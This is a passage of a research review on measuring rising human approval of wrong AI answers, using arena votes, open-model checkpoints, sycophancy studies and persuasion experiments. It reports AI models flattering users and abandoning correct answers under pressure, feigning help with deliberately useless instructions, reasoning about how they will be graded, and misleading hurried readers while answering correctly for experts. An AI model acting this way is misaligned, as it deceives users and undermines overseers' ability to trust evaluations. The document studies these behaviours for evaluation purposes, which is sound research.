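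### Whether voters prefer correct answers

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, looked at correctness alongside style. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and pick the one that showed more of a given trait, such as confidence. They then measured how well those picks matched the human votes:

strength = κ × relevance

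Here κ is agreement beyond chance, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI annotator found a difference. A strength of zero means the trait gives no information about the vote.

| Trait of the answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident | 0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
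| More concise | −0.09 |

If the annotator had found a difference in every pair, a strength of 0.17 would mean that voters chose the more formatted answer about 59% of the time. They would have chosen the more correct answer 56% of the time.

These strengths don't show that voters care more about formatting than about facts, because two answers nearly always differ in formatting, but often neither is more correct. If correctness differed in only a fifth of the pairs, a strength of 0.11 for correctness would mean that voters picked the more correct answer in 78% of those pairs. The annotator's judgments of correctness are also unverified. If it tended to rate well-formatted answers as more correct, some of the 0.11 would reflect a preference for formatting.

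The negative figure for admitting uncertainty would give a company that optimizes for arena votes a small incentive to train its models not to express doubt. But Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that conveys a model's doubts helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

People say they want accurate answers. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described their ideal AI and then talked to several models. The most common request was truthfulness, which 49% of people asked for.

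Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also fact-checked a random sample of 50 conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Only 12 contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. That is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that users sometimes prefer less accurate answers outside experiments designed to produce that result. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda, so persuasive writing doesn't explain every vote for a false answer.

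Surge AI reviewed 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the rectangular pan has almost twice the area. Surge AI sells human evaluation of AI models, so it benefits from doubts about volunteer voters. It also doesn't explain how it chose the votes or judged the answers, and the 52% measures disagreement rather than factual error.

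The most systematic evidence concerns citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web and collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims, fetch the page cited for each claim and decide whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley–Terry model.

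Supporting citations were associated with winning (coefficient 0.29), and irrelevant citations were associated with it almost as strongly (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded the presence of a citation without checking whether it supported the claim. Some irrelevant citations linked to tangentially related pages, and others accompanied claims that differed subtly from what the page said.

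A claim with an irrelevant citation may still be true, so these figures don't measure approval of false answers. They are also correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. But they identify one way approval could rise without an increase in correctness. A new release could gain votes by adding links that don't support its claims.

### Adding a correctness check to the votes

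An arena could also verify the answers, by running each model's code against hidden tests for programming prompts and checking answers to factual questions against a trusted source. Votes between a right answer and a wrong one would be the most useful, because they show how often voters choose the wrong one.

These votes would measure discrimination but not leniency. Suppose voters choose the right answer in 70% of such pairs. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, and if voters simply choose the answer that seems more correct,

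d′ = √2 × z(0.70) = 0.74

A lenient voter who would approve both answers and a strict voter who would reject both can cast the same preference vote. The votes therefore can't measure response bias, the false approval rate or the approval–correctness gap. The arena could measure all three by also asking voters whether they think each answer is correct. When both answers are wrong, this question would also show whether voters noticed, which a preference vote can't do.

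To compare two releases, the arena would have to keep the older one in rotation, so that both are matched against the same opponents and judged by the same voters on the same kinds of prompts. It would also need many votes, because most prompts can't be checked. In Search Arena, only 19% of prompts asked for a simple fact. If one answer was right and the other wrong in a fifth of those matches, the 12,652 votes would contain about 490 useful pairs, or 38 wrong answers for each of the 13 models. If voters preferred 30% of a model's wrong answers, that rate would have a margin of error of about 15 points. At the same rates, the two million Chatbot Arena matches that Singh and colleagues examined would provide roughly 320 wrong answers for each of 243 models, close to the 350 needed to detect a 10-point rise in false approval.

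## Tracing the gap through released open-model checkpoints

Arena votes don't record whether voters thought an answer was correct, and researchers can't go back and ask them. But if the old models still exist, researchers can have them answer questions today and ask new raters whether they think each answer is correct. This works best when the developer has published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

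### Why closed models are hard to study backwards

A company that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw it. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, used GPT-4.1 instead of the planned GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had ended API access to GPT-4.5 by the time the experiment ran. A company can also change a model and keep its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, so answers collected now may not come from the model that people used a year ago.

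Even when a closed model stays available, outsiders can test only the finished model. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their models for download or disclose the data and techniques behind them. If false approval rises between two of their releases, nobody outside the company can test an intermediate version to find out when it rose.

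Downloadable models don't always let researchers isolate the effect of human-feedback training. Meta publishes base and finished versions of its Llama models, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out that the step between them combines human-feedback training with instruction tuning, safety filtering and formatting. Alibaba has not released a base model for Qwen 3 32B, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

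### What the open families release

A fully open family comes with its training data and code as well as its checkpoints. Its models may go through four stages:

- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text, which produces a base model.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers in which one has the label "better". Most open families use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.
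- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

The table shows which stages have public checkpoints.

| Family | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Many checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | Thousands of checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | Base model only (Meta's Llama 3.1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
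| Apertus 1.5 | Base model | Yes | Yes | A reinforcement-learning stage before preference training |
| SmolLM3 | Many checkpoints | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pythia | Many checkpoints | No | No | No |
| Olmicro | 1,707 checkpoints | No | No | No |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, makes the OLMo, Tülu and Olmicro models. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is the most useful for this purpose because several lines of training start from the same 7-billion-parameter base. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists a "Think" line for explicit reasoning, an "Instruct" line for conversation, and an "RL-Zero" line that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The update to Olmo 3.1 a month later also allows a rare and useful comparison. VentureBeat reports that Ai2 produced the new 32-billion-parameter Think model by extending its best reinforcement-learning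 run, so the two releases should differ mainly in the amount of one kind of training.

Pythia, a suite of models from 2023, helped researchers study how models memorize and learn, but it is of little use for measuring approval. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a modern counterpart to Pythia, with five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Researchers can use either suite to study the effects of fine-tuning or preference training only if they carry out those stages themselves.

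Much larger open models now exist. In September 2026, the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, which includes six models of up to 375 billion parameters, with data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Anyone planning a study around it should first check which post-training stages (those after pretraining) have separate checkpoints at the size they want.

### Running a retrospective study

Suppose researchers choose four checkpoints from one line of Olmo 3: the base model and the model after each stage of training (SFT, DPO and RLVR). The study has seven steps.

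1. They record the exact version of each checkpoint. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) does this by listing the identifying hash of every model file it used, which lets others load identical weights.
2. They choose 300 questions with an independent check, preferably questions written after the last checkpoint's release.
3. Every checkpoint answers every question once, with the same wording, the same length limit and the same sampling settings. This gives 1,200 answers.
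4. They run the tests or apply the answer key to all 1,200.
5. They remove anything that identifies the checkpoint, shuffle the answers and have one panel judge them within a few weeks.
6. They calculate approval, correctness, false approval and false rejection for each checkpoint.
7. They subtract each checkpoint's figures from those of the next and assign the difference to the stage in between.

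With three raters per answer, the panel makes 3,600 judgments. At five minutes each, that is 300 hours of work, or $6,000 at $20 an hour. Specialists at the $150 an hour assumed earlier would cost $45,000.

Each question has four answers and each answer needs three verdicts, so the study needs at least 12 raters if no rater may see the same question twice. Twelve raters could each judge one answer to every question, 75 from each checkpoint, in about 25 hours. This equal split keeps a lenient rater from favouring one checkpoint.

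The sample is large enough to detect only fairly big changes. If two neighbouring checkpoints each answer 60% of the questions correctly, each has 120 wrong answers, with 360 verdicts on them. By the earlier clustering formula, with 17% of the variation lying between answers, each checkpoint's 360 verdicts are equivalent to about 270 independent ones. For false approval near 40%, the difference between the checkpoints has a margin of error of about 8 points. A 12-point rise after DPO would be clearly detectable, but a 2-point fall after RLVR would be too small to distinguish from chance.

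The base model continues text instead of answering questions, so it may not follow a chat format or may generate further questions. Researchers can first show it a few sample questions with answers, but then its prompt differs from the others', and raters may still recognize its odd output. Researchers should count incoherent output separately, as with avoided questions. If they mainly want to study preference training, they could drop the base model and use its 75 hours for more questions for the other three.

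### What remains uncertain after the comparison

Because one panel judges all the answers in one period, changes in the raters can't explain a difference between checkpoints, and neither can changes in the questions. But training may still remove easy mistakes first, as described earlier.

This problem is probably worst between the base model and SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information from its prompt. Out of 400 attempts, the base model failed 194 times, the SFT checkpoint 58 times, and the two later checkpoints 49 and 48 times. If ordinary questions follow the same pattern, the later checkpoints will make similar numbers of mistakes, many of them on the same questions, so the comparison limited to questions that both models got wrong would keep most of its data.

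Test questions that leak into training data are easier to deal with in OLMo models than in closed ones. A question published after OLMo 2 but before Olmo 3 could be in the newer model's training data, and researchers can check by searching that data, which Ai2 publishes. They could also use only questions from 2026, which couldn't be in either family's training data.

The hardest problem is that a single training stage changes several things at once. The SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 differ in their training prompts, the models that wrote the example answers, the training objective and the total amount of training. If false approval rose between the two checkpoints, we would know that it happened during the DPO stage, but any of these differences could be the cause.

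The name "preference training" can also wrongly suggest that people chose the preferred answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the "better" answer is simply the one from a large Qwen model and the "worse" answer is the one from a small Qwen model. GPT-4.1 picked the better answer in most of the rest. Tülu 3's labels also come from a GPT judge. Because no human approved the answers in these pairs, even a clean result from either family would not directly test the claim that training on *human* approval makes mistakes more convincing.

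### Earlier comparisons of public checkpoints

No one seems to have published a full study in which human raters judge answers from public checkpoints against an answer key. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared raw and tuned models, but did not report the human verdicts by model. The closest existing studies measure related behaviour, mostly sycophancy, and use automatic scoring.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B over the course of their training. Language models judged the responses. The table shows how many percentage points each stage added to the sycophancy score for the two model families with the same training stages.

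| What the model does | Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when the user objects | Olmo 3 | −17.9 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| | Tülu 3 | −8.1 | −5.8 | +0.6 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | Olmo 3 | +8.0 | +2.2 | +11.7 |
| | Tülu 3 | +12.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| Flatters the user's self-image | Olmo 3 | +31.0 | +4.0 | −1.1 |
| | Tülu 3 | +27.0 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Across all three families, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest rise at any stage after SFT came from RLVR, which rewards verifiable correctness and would not obviously make a model agree with people's politics. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. However, they acknowledge that frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the SFT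 data.

SmolLM3's base model gave up right answers 65.9% of the time. Mid-training brought the rate down to 24.5%, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then more than doubled it, to 53.4%. Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints would make fine-tuning appear to have helped.

Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training. Their simulated user challenged right answers with 11 different objections, such as telling the model that it was wrong and should admit the mistake. Olmo 3 7B gave up 12% of its right answers after SFT and 32% after DPO, compared with 60.5% and 63.8% in Yang and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues used different questions, and their rebuttals escalated over four steps, up to invoking a citation. Perhaps pressure that strong moves even the SFT checkpoint so often that DPO's effect hardly shows. But both groups found that Tülu 3 became slightly less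 likely to give way after DPO.

The studies disagree even about base models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models already favour an answer that the prompt attributes to someone else, but largely keep their own answer when a user merely objects. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training and found that most models gave way under pressure before post-training began. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, whereas Yao and colleagues used questions the model had got right on its own. A model may well defend its own answer more firmly than one it was given. Yao and colleagues also point out that a model that changes its answer less often may give the user's claim just as much weight but have started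 out more certain.

Some comparisons found no clear effect. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that pretend to help with a harmful request but give deliberately useless instructions. In the public checkpoints of the Tülu 3 and MiroThinker families, this behavior was slightly more common after SFT than after DPO, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that after SFT, Olmo 3 was almost insensitive to fabricated statistics in its sources, and no later training stage changed this much.

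*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that every stage of post-training concentrated the models' probability on fewer possible answers, both in Tülu 3 and in Zephyr, a family based on a Mistral model. A model could then assign a higher probability to a wrong answer. Raters can't see those probabilities, so this would affect false approval only if the answer's wording also sounded more confident.

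*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measured people's reactions stage by stage, although it trained its own models. Fine-tuning on persuasive text increased a model's effect on participants' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference training had no measurable further effect (−0.01). However, the study measured attitude change rather than approval of wrong answers, and its fine-tuning data was designed to persuade.

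### From a stage to its cause

Besides comparing checkpoints, Blank and colleagues repeated preference training from Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint, changing one thing at a time. This method would suit a study with raters. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6%.

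The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, and Olmo 3 seems to have learned that difference from answers that look harmless. Only 11 examples in the preference dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to the user. Fine-tuning on all the better answers, without the worse ones, had less than half the effect of DPO.

They then rewrote Tülu 3's preference data with the same two Qwen models. Training on the rewritten data more than doubled sycophancy from its level after SFT, whereas training on the official data had slightly lowered it. Which models wrote the answers therefore mattered more than whether preference training took place. Researchers who found a rise in false approval at one stage could likewise rewrite that stage's data and retrain the model, then have a panel judge the original and retrained versions together.

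### How far the results carry over to closed models

Ai2 put both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 through the same three stages after pretraining, but DPO made one more likely to abandon right answers and the other slightly less likely. Because the direction of the effect differs between these two recipes, there is little basis for predicting it for OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

Sharing a base model doesn't help much either. Huang and Cai tried to predict the questions on which the finished Tülu 3 8B would give way under pressure. Using its own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the prediction error left after accounting for how the model behaved without pressure. Using a different model trained from the same Llama base removed only 19%. The particular mistakes that fool people may be just as specific to one model's training, though no one has tested this.

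The sycophancy results also come mostly from small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which make many mistakes that frontier models no longer make. Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in more under pressure, so small models might understate that problem. K2 Horizon could narrow the size gap, but its developers would still choose different data from a closed-model company. At least some closed models learn from real users' reactions, as the GPT-4o update did, while the preference labels in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 come from AI systems or rules.

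An open-model study could still show that an ordinary public training recipe raises false approval in people, and identify the stage where this happens. That would be stronger evidence than a purpose-built experiment with unusual rewards, but a null result would not show that closed models are free of the problem. Developers of closed models already have the checkpoints that outsiders lack, so they could run the same 300-hour study internally and publish the false approval rate at each stage without releasing any weights.

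## Deciding what a widening gap means

If false approval rises from one release to the next, the developer has to work out why before acting. Training that rewarded convincing mistakes is one possible cause, but at least six others can widen the gap or raise false approval. Several can operate at once, so the developer needs to estimate how much each contributed to the rise.

### Seven explanations and their tests

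| Explanation | What it predicts | What would rule it out as the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the answer key | Many of the "mistakes" that raters approved are really right answers | Experts recheck every answer that the key marked wrong and overturn few |
| A changed panel | The new panel also approves more of the old, stored mistakes | The rise remains when one panel judges every release |
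| Contamination | The gap jumps when fresh questions replace leaked ones | The rise remains when every release answers the same fresh questions |
| Better recognition of right answers | The gap widens because false rejection falls, while false approval stays flat | False rejection has not fallen |
| A harder mix of errors | The rise disappears among mistakes that are equally hard to spot | The rise is about as large at every level of difficulty |
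| Fluency gained as a by-product | Raters approve more right and wrong answers alike, and the rise disappears when editors put all answers in one plain style | The rise survives the rewriting |
| Training that rewarded convincing errors | False approval jumps when training rewards approval, and much less in a copy trained on correctness | The copy trained on correctness shows the same jump |

Contamination is on the list because fixing it makes the gap suddenly look wider. Leaked answers narrow the gap by inflating measured correctness, which drops back to its true level when the developer replaces the leaked questions with fresh ones.

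A panel's accuracy can change a lot even when the developer recruits from the same pool. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Without AI help, individual accuracy was 75.1% in an early wave and 82.7% in a later one, when the pool was more practiced. If the model had changed between those waves, the panel's improvement could have hidden a rise in how convincing the model's mistakes were.

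Which raters are kept also matters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The effect may be smaller for factual answers, because correctness is less a matter of opinion than harm is.

Some evidence also supports the fluency explanation. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A model could improve on all three simply by writing better.

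### A rise that mostly disappears

Suppose Developer A tests four releases on the same 10,000 questions. Most developers would use fewer questions, but using this many keeps random noise small.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 67% | 75% | 83% | 91% |
| Correct by the answer key | 70% | 76% | 82% | 88% |
| Gap (points) | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| False approval | 37% | 43% | 51% | 62% |

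The gap has widened by 6 points and false approval has risen by 25, although the model has improved a great deal. Developer A now makes the following checks.

Experts recheck every answer scored as wrong against the answer key, without seeing the raters' verdicts. At each release, they find that 400 of these answers are right. These made up 13% of the supposed mistakes at the first release and a third at the fourth, and raters had approved most of them. Once they are no longer counted as mistakes, false approval rises from 30% at the first release to 45% at the fourth. The gap still widens by 6 points, now from −7 to −1, because the key's errors had lowered measured correctness by 4 points at every release.

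The current panel judges stored answers from all four releases. It approves 36% of the first release's mistakes and 86% of its right answers, compared with 30% and 80% for the original panel. When the current panel judges all the answers, the gap is −1 at every release. False approval still rises, but only by 9 points.

**Contamination.** Developer A finds 1,000 questions whose answers had leaked before the fourth release's training ended. The fourth release got all of them right. Dropping these questions lowers its correctness from 92% to 91.1% and moves its gap from −1 to −0.6, so contamination had hidden a little of the widening. Its false approval stays at 45%, because none of its mistakes were on those questions. The other releases' rates don't change.

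Even with one panel, approval of right answers rises from 86% for the first release to 95% for the fourth. By the earlier decomposition, using the full set of questions, this adds about 7.5 points to the gap and the rise in false approval adds 1.5. Improved correctness subtracts 9, so the gap hardly moves. Most of what pushed the gap up was therefore better recognition of right answers, which is a welcome change.

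**The mix of errors.** A separate panel sorts the mistakes by how hard they are to spot. Easy-to-spot mistakes fall from 60% of the total in the first release to 45% in the fourth. Raters approve 20% of the first release's easy-to-spot mistakes and 23% of the fourth's. For hard-to-spot mistakes, the rates are 60% and 63%. If the fourth release had the same mix of mistakes as the first, false approval would rise from 36% to 39%.

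| False approval | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first measured | 37% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 25 points |
| After rechecking the key | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 15 points |
| With one panel | 36% | 39% | 42% | 45% | 9 points |
| Without leaked questions | 36% | 39% | 42% | 45% | 9 points |
| Reweighted to the first mix | 36% | 37% | 38% | 39% | 3 points |

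The remaining 3 points have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, even if every verdict is independent. They could come from chance, better writing or slightly more persuasive mistakes. Errors in sorting the mistakes could also leave a small rise, as in an earlier example. Developer A has little reason to change its training on this evidence, though it should keep measuring.

### The same figures with a different outcome

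Developer B starts with the same figures for approval, correctness, gap and false approval across four releases, but its checks give different results. Experts find no errors in the answer key. When the current panel judges all the stored answers, false approval for the four releases is 38%, 44%, 52% and 62%, and the gap still widens by about 4 points. Removing leaked questions changes nothing. Reweighting for the mix of errors gives 38%, 43%, 51% and 60%, so 22 points of the original 25-point rise in false approval remain, with a margin of about 3.

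The new releases might just be more fluent, since the current panel also approves more of their right answers (95% for the fourth release, against 82% for the first). The panel's d′, which measures how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, rises only from 1.2 to 1.3, so most of the change is in its willingness to approve.

Developer B therefore has editors rewrite 1,000 mistakes from the first release and 1,000 from the fourth, in the first release's mix. The editors rewrite them all in the same plain style and to the same length, but leave the errors in place. Raters who haven't seen the originals approve 36% of the first release's rewritten mistakes and 52% of the fourth's. Wording and length thus account for roughly 6 of the 22 points. The other 16 must come from something the editors kept, such as invented evidence, selectively chosen facts or a chain of reasoning with a subtler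 flaw.

This is good evidence that Developer B's later mistakes are harder for its panel to reject. Editing is an imperfect control, since an editor may clean up one release's arguments more than the other's. The sorting by difficulty may also have missed some differences in the errors themselves.

One developer's four releases also can't establish a general trend. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of four families on a measure of epistemic honesty. All four newer models scored higher, but the test across families gave a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with four pairs. On the same test, six families would all have to move in the same direction to reach the usual 5% level.

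### Convincing mistakes, their cause and the model's aims

People often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Raters find the newer model's wrong answers more convincing.
- Training caused this change.
- The model aims to convince raters.

Gap data can support the claim that wrong answers have become more convincing if the developer breaks the gap down and makes the checks above. Developer B has done both, so the claim holds for its panel, questions and time limit. Specialists might still reject most of the same answers.

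To show that training was the cause, the developer has to compare versions of one model that differ only in training, because successive releases usually differ in size, training data and much else. Developer B could train two copies of a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, one on human approval and one on verified correctness. Suppose false approval on equally difficult mistakes is 40% before this training, 58% in the copy trained on approval and 43% in the copy trained on correctness. Rewarding approval instead of correctness would account for about 15 percentage points.

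Wen and colleagues used a control of this form, although critics dispute whether the team tested ordinary training. In Liang and colleagues' shopping test, all four kinds of misleading language they measured, including weasel words and empty rhetoric, became more common after training. They didn't measure how often people judged wrong answers correct. The copy trained on correctness matters to the comparison because, in Pang and colleagues' experiment, false approval rose even though the reward depended only on correctness.

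An approval rate cannot establish that a model aims to convince, because raters respond only to what they read. A model that plans to mislead them and a model that has merely learned a plausible style could write the same wrong answer, and raters would judge both the same way. The earlier account of how optimization favours high-scoring answers does not assume any plan.

Evidence of an aim would have to come from elsewhere. Researchers could test whether a model gives the right answer when it expects an expert to check, but a convenient wrong one when it expects a hurried reader. They could also examine its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning is relevant, but a model might think about grading in order to answer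 correctly. Finding no such reasoning wouldn't rule out an aim, since a model may not write down everything that influences its answer. The card cautions that failing to observe failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Persuasion on request

Experiments show that language models can talk people into wrong answers when instructed to. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-option questions, which included trivia, misleading "illusion" questions and forecasts. Some people worked alone, and the others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. Both kinds of persuader were told to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money for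 steering them as instructed.

| Share of answers correct | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers followed Claude on 88.6% of the questions where it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of those where it argued for a wrong one. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. People working alone got 70.2% right, so Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the truth and lowered it more when it argued against it. Treating these averages as approval rates gives a d′ of about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with people. Bias differs more, because quiz takers were more willing to follow Claude whether it was right or wrong.

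Claude started the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point of that lead per question, mostly because people increasingly resisted its arguments for wrong answers. Compliance averaged 60.5% after someone had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Raters may likewise become more suspicious after catching a model's mistake, which is another reason to shuffle the answers from different releases.

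In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers across four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours each, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the other experiment, AI increased real donations to a charity, relative to the same kind of control, by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

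The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they supply. They averaged 294 words per message against the debaters' 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters coached on how to match it. People also had little sense of which claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

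That finding is relevant to the fluency explanation, because a release whose answers contain more claims might gain approval for its mistakes even if nobody trained it to mislead. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion and donations, not judgments of whether an answer was correct. The effect on opinion also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

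In both studies, the researchers told the model to persuade, so like the earlier tests with assigned answers, the studies measured an ability, not how often a model misleads people unasked. A model that is very persuasive on request may still admit doubt in ordinary use, and a poor debater may make many plausible mistakes. Persuasive ability and the rate of unprompted misleading can also change in opposite directions between releases, so neither study can replace the missing training comparison.

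### Using AI critiques to see what raters missed

Raters who approve a wrong answer may be unable to recognize the error, or they may have missed an error they could recognize. A developer can distinguish these cases by showing raters an AI-written critique that points to a possible fault. If they then reject the answer for a sound reason, they were able to recognize the error but had missed it.

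McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find faults in answers, mainly in code. Much of the training used code into which paid contractors had inserted bugs, so the researchers knew which bugs were there. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than the contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review.

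The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor checked answers rated flawless without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

The difference suggests that the contractors could recognize many errors once something drew their attention to them. It probably overstates what the critiques added, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the 24% figure, and these may have been worse to begin with. Some of the lowered ratings may also have been wrong, since CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs and there was no independent check on correctness.

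For this reason, the test must include right answers as well as mistakes. Suppose Developer B gives its raters critiques and false approval for the fourth release falls from 62% to 30%. If approval of right answers falls only from 95% to 92%, d′ rises from 1.3 to 1.9, and the raters have become better at finding errors. If approval of right answers falls to 79%, d′ stays at 1.3, and the critiques have only made the raters stricter.

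How much an AI assistant helps raters depends heavily on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues tested several versions of a fact-checking assistant on 280 sentences it was unsure about. Showing raters only its search results and selected evidence raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and did not measurably reduce accuracy on the sentences the assistant had misjudged. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they did worse on those misjudged sentences than raters with no help. In a later wave with more practised raters, even the evidence no longer helped.

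More recent studies confirm that showing raters an answer can mislead them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments on safety-related tasks, such as spotting unsafe plans. On questions the AI model got wrong, the combined vote of three people was right 36.7% of the time when they worked unaided and 20.6% of the time when they had three AI-suggested answers to choose from. The researchers describe this as an observational comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

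An assistant that writes critiques for raters can talk them out of correct judgments, and a developer might then wrongly conclude that the raters couldn't detect the errors. Critiques should therefore point to a specific line, source or step that raters can check, and should not recommend a verdict.

Raters may be able to use such critiques even on questions they couldn't answer themselves. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched those of a much stronger model 95.3% of the time. The paper treated the stronger model's verdicts as correct, and whether people show the same pattern is untested.

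Raters may be able to detect errors even when critiques don't help them, because the critic can be fooled too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases in which an AI critic endorsed a wrong answer. In 85–100% of the reviews of these cases, the critic had accepted the answer's framing instead of checking it. Before concluding that raters can't detect an error, a developer should try a different critic, or tell raters exactly where the known error is and see whether they recognize it.

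### What developers report now

A partial check of 2026 system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, found none that reports both human approval and verified correctness for the same answers across successive releases. The check did not cover reports by government institutes. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute worked on Hackenburg's and Shi's studies, but neither study follows a series of releases.

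Companies publish related measurements. The honesty chapter of one Anthropic system card has separate sections on human feedback and factual questions. OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on how safely they respond to harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. To report false approval, a company would also have to show raters the answers to its factual questions, including stored answers from the previous release, and publish the raters' verdicts separately for right and wrong answers.
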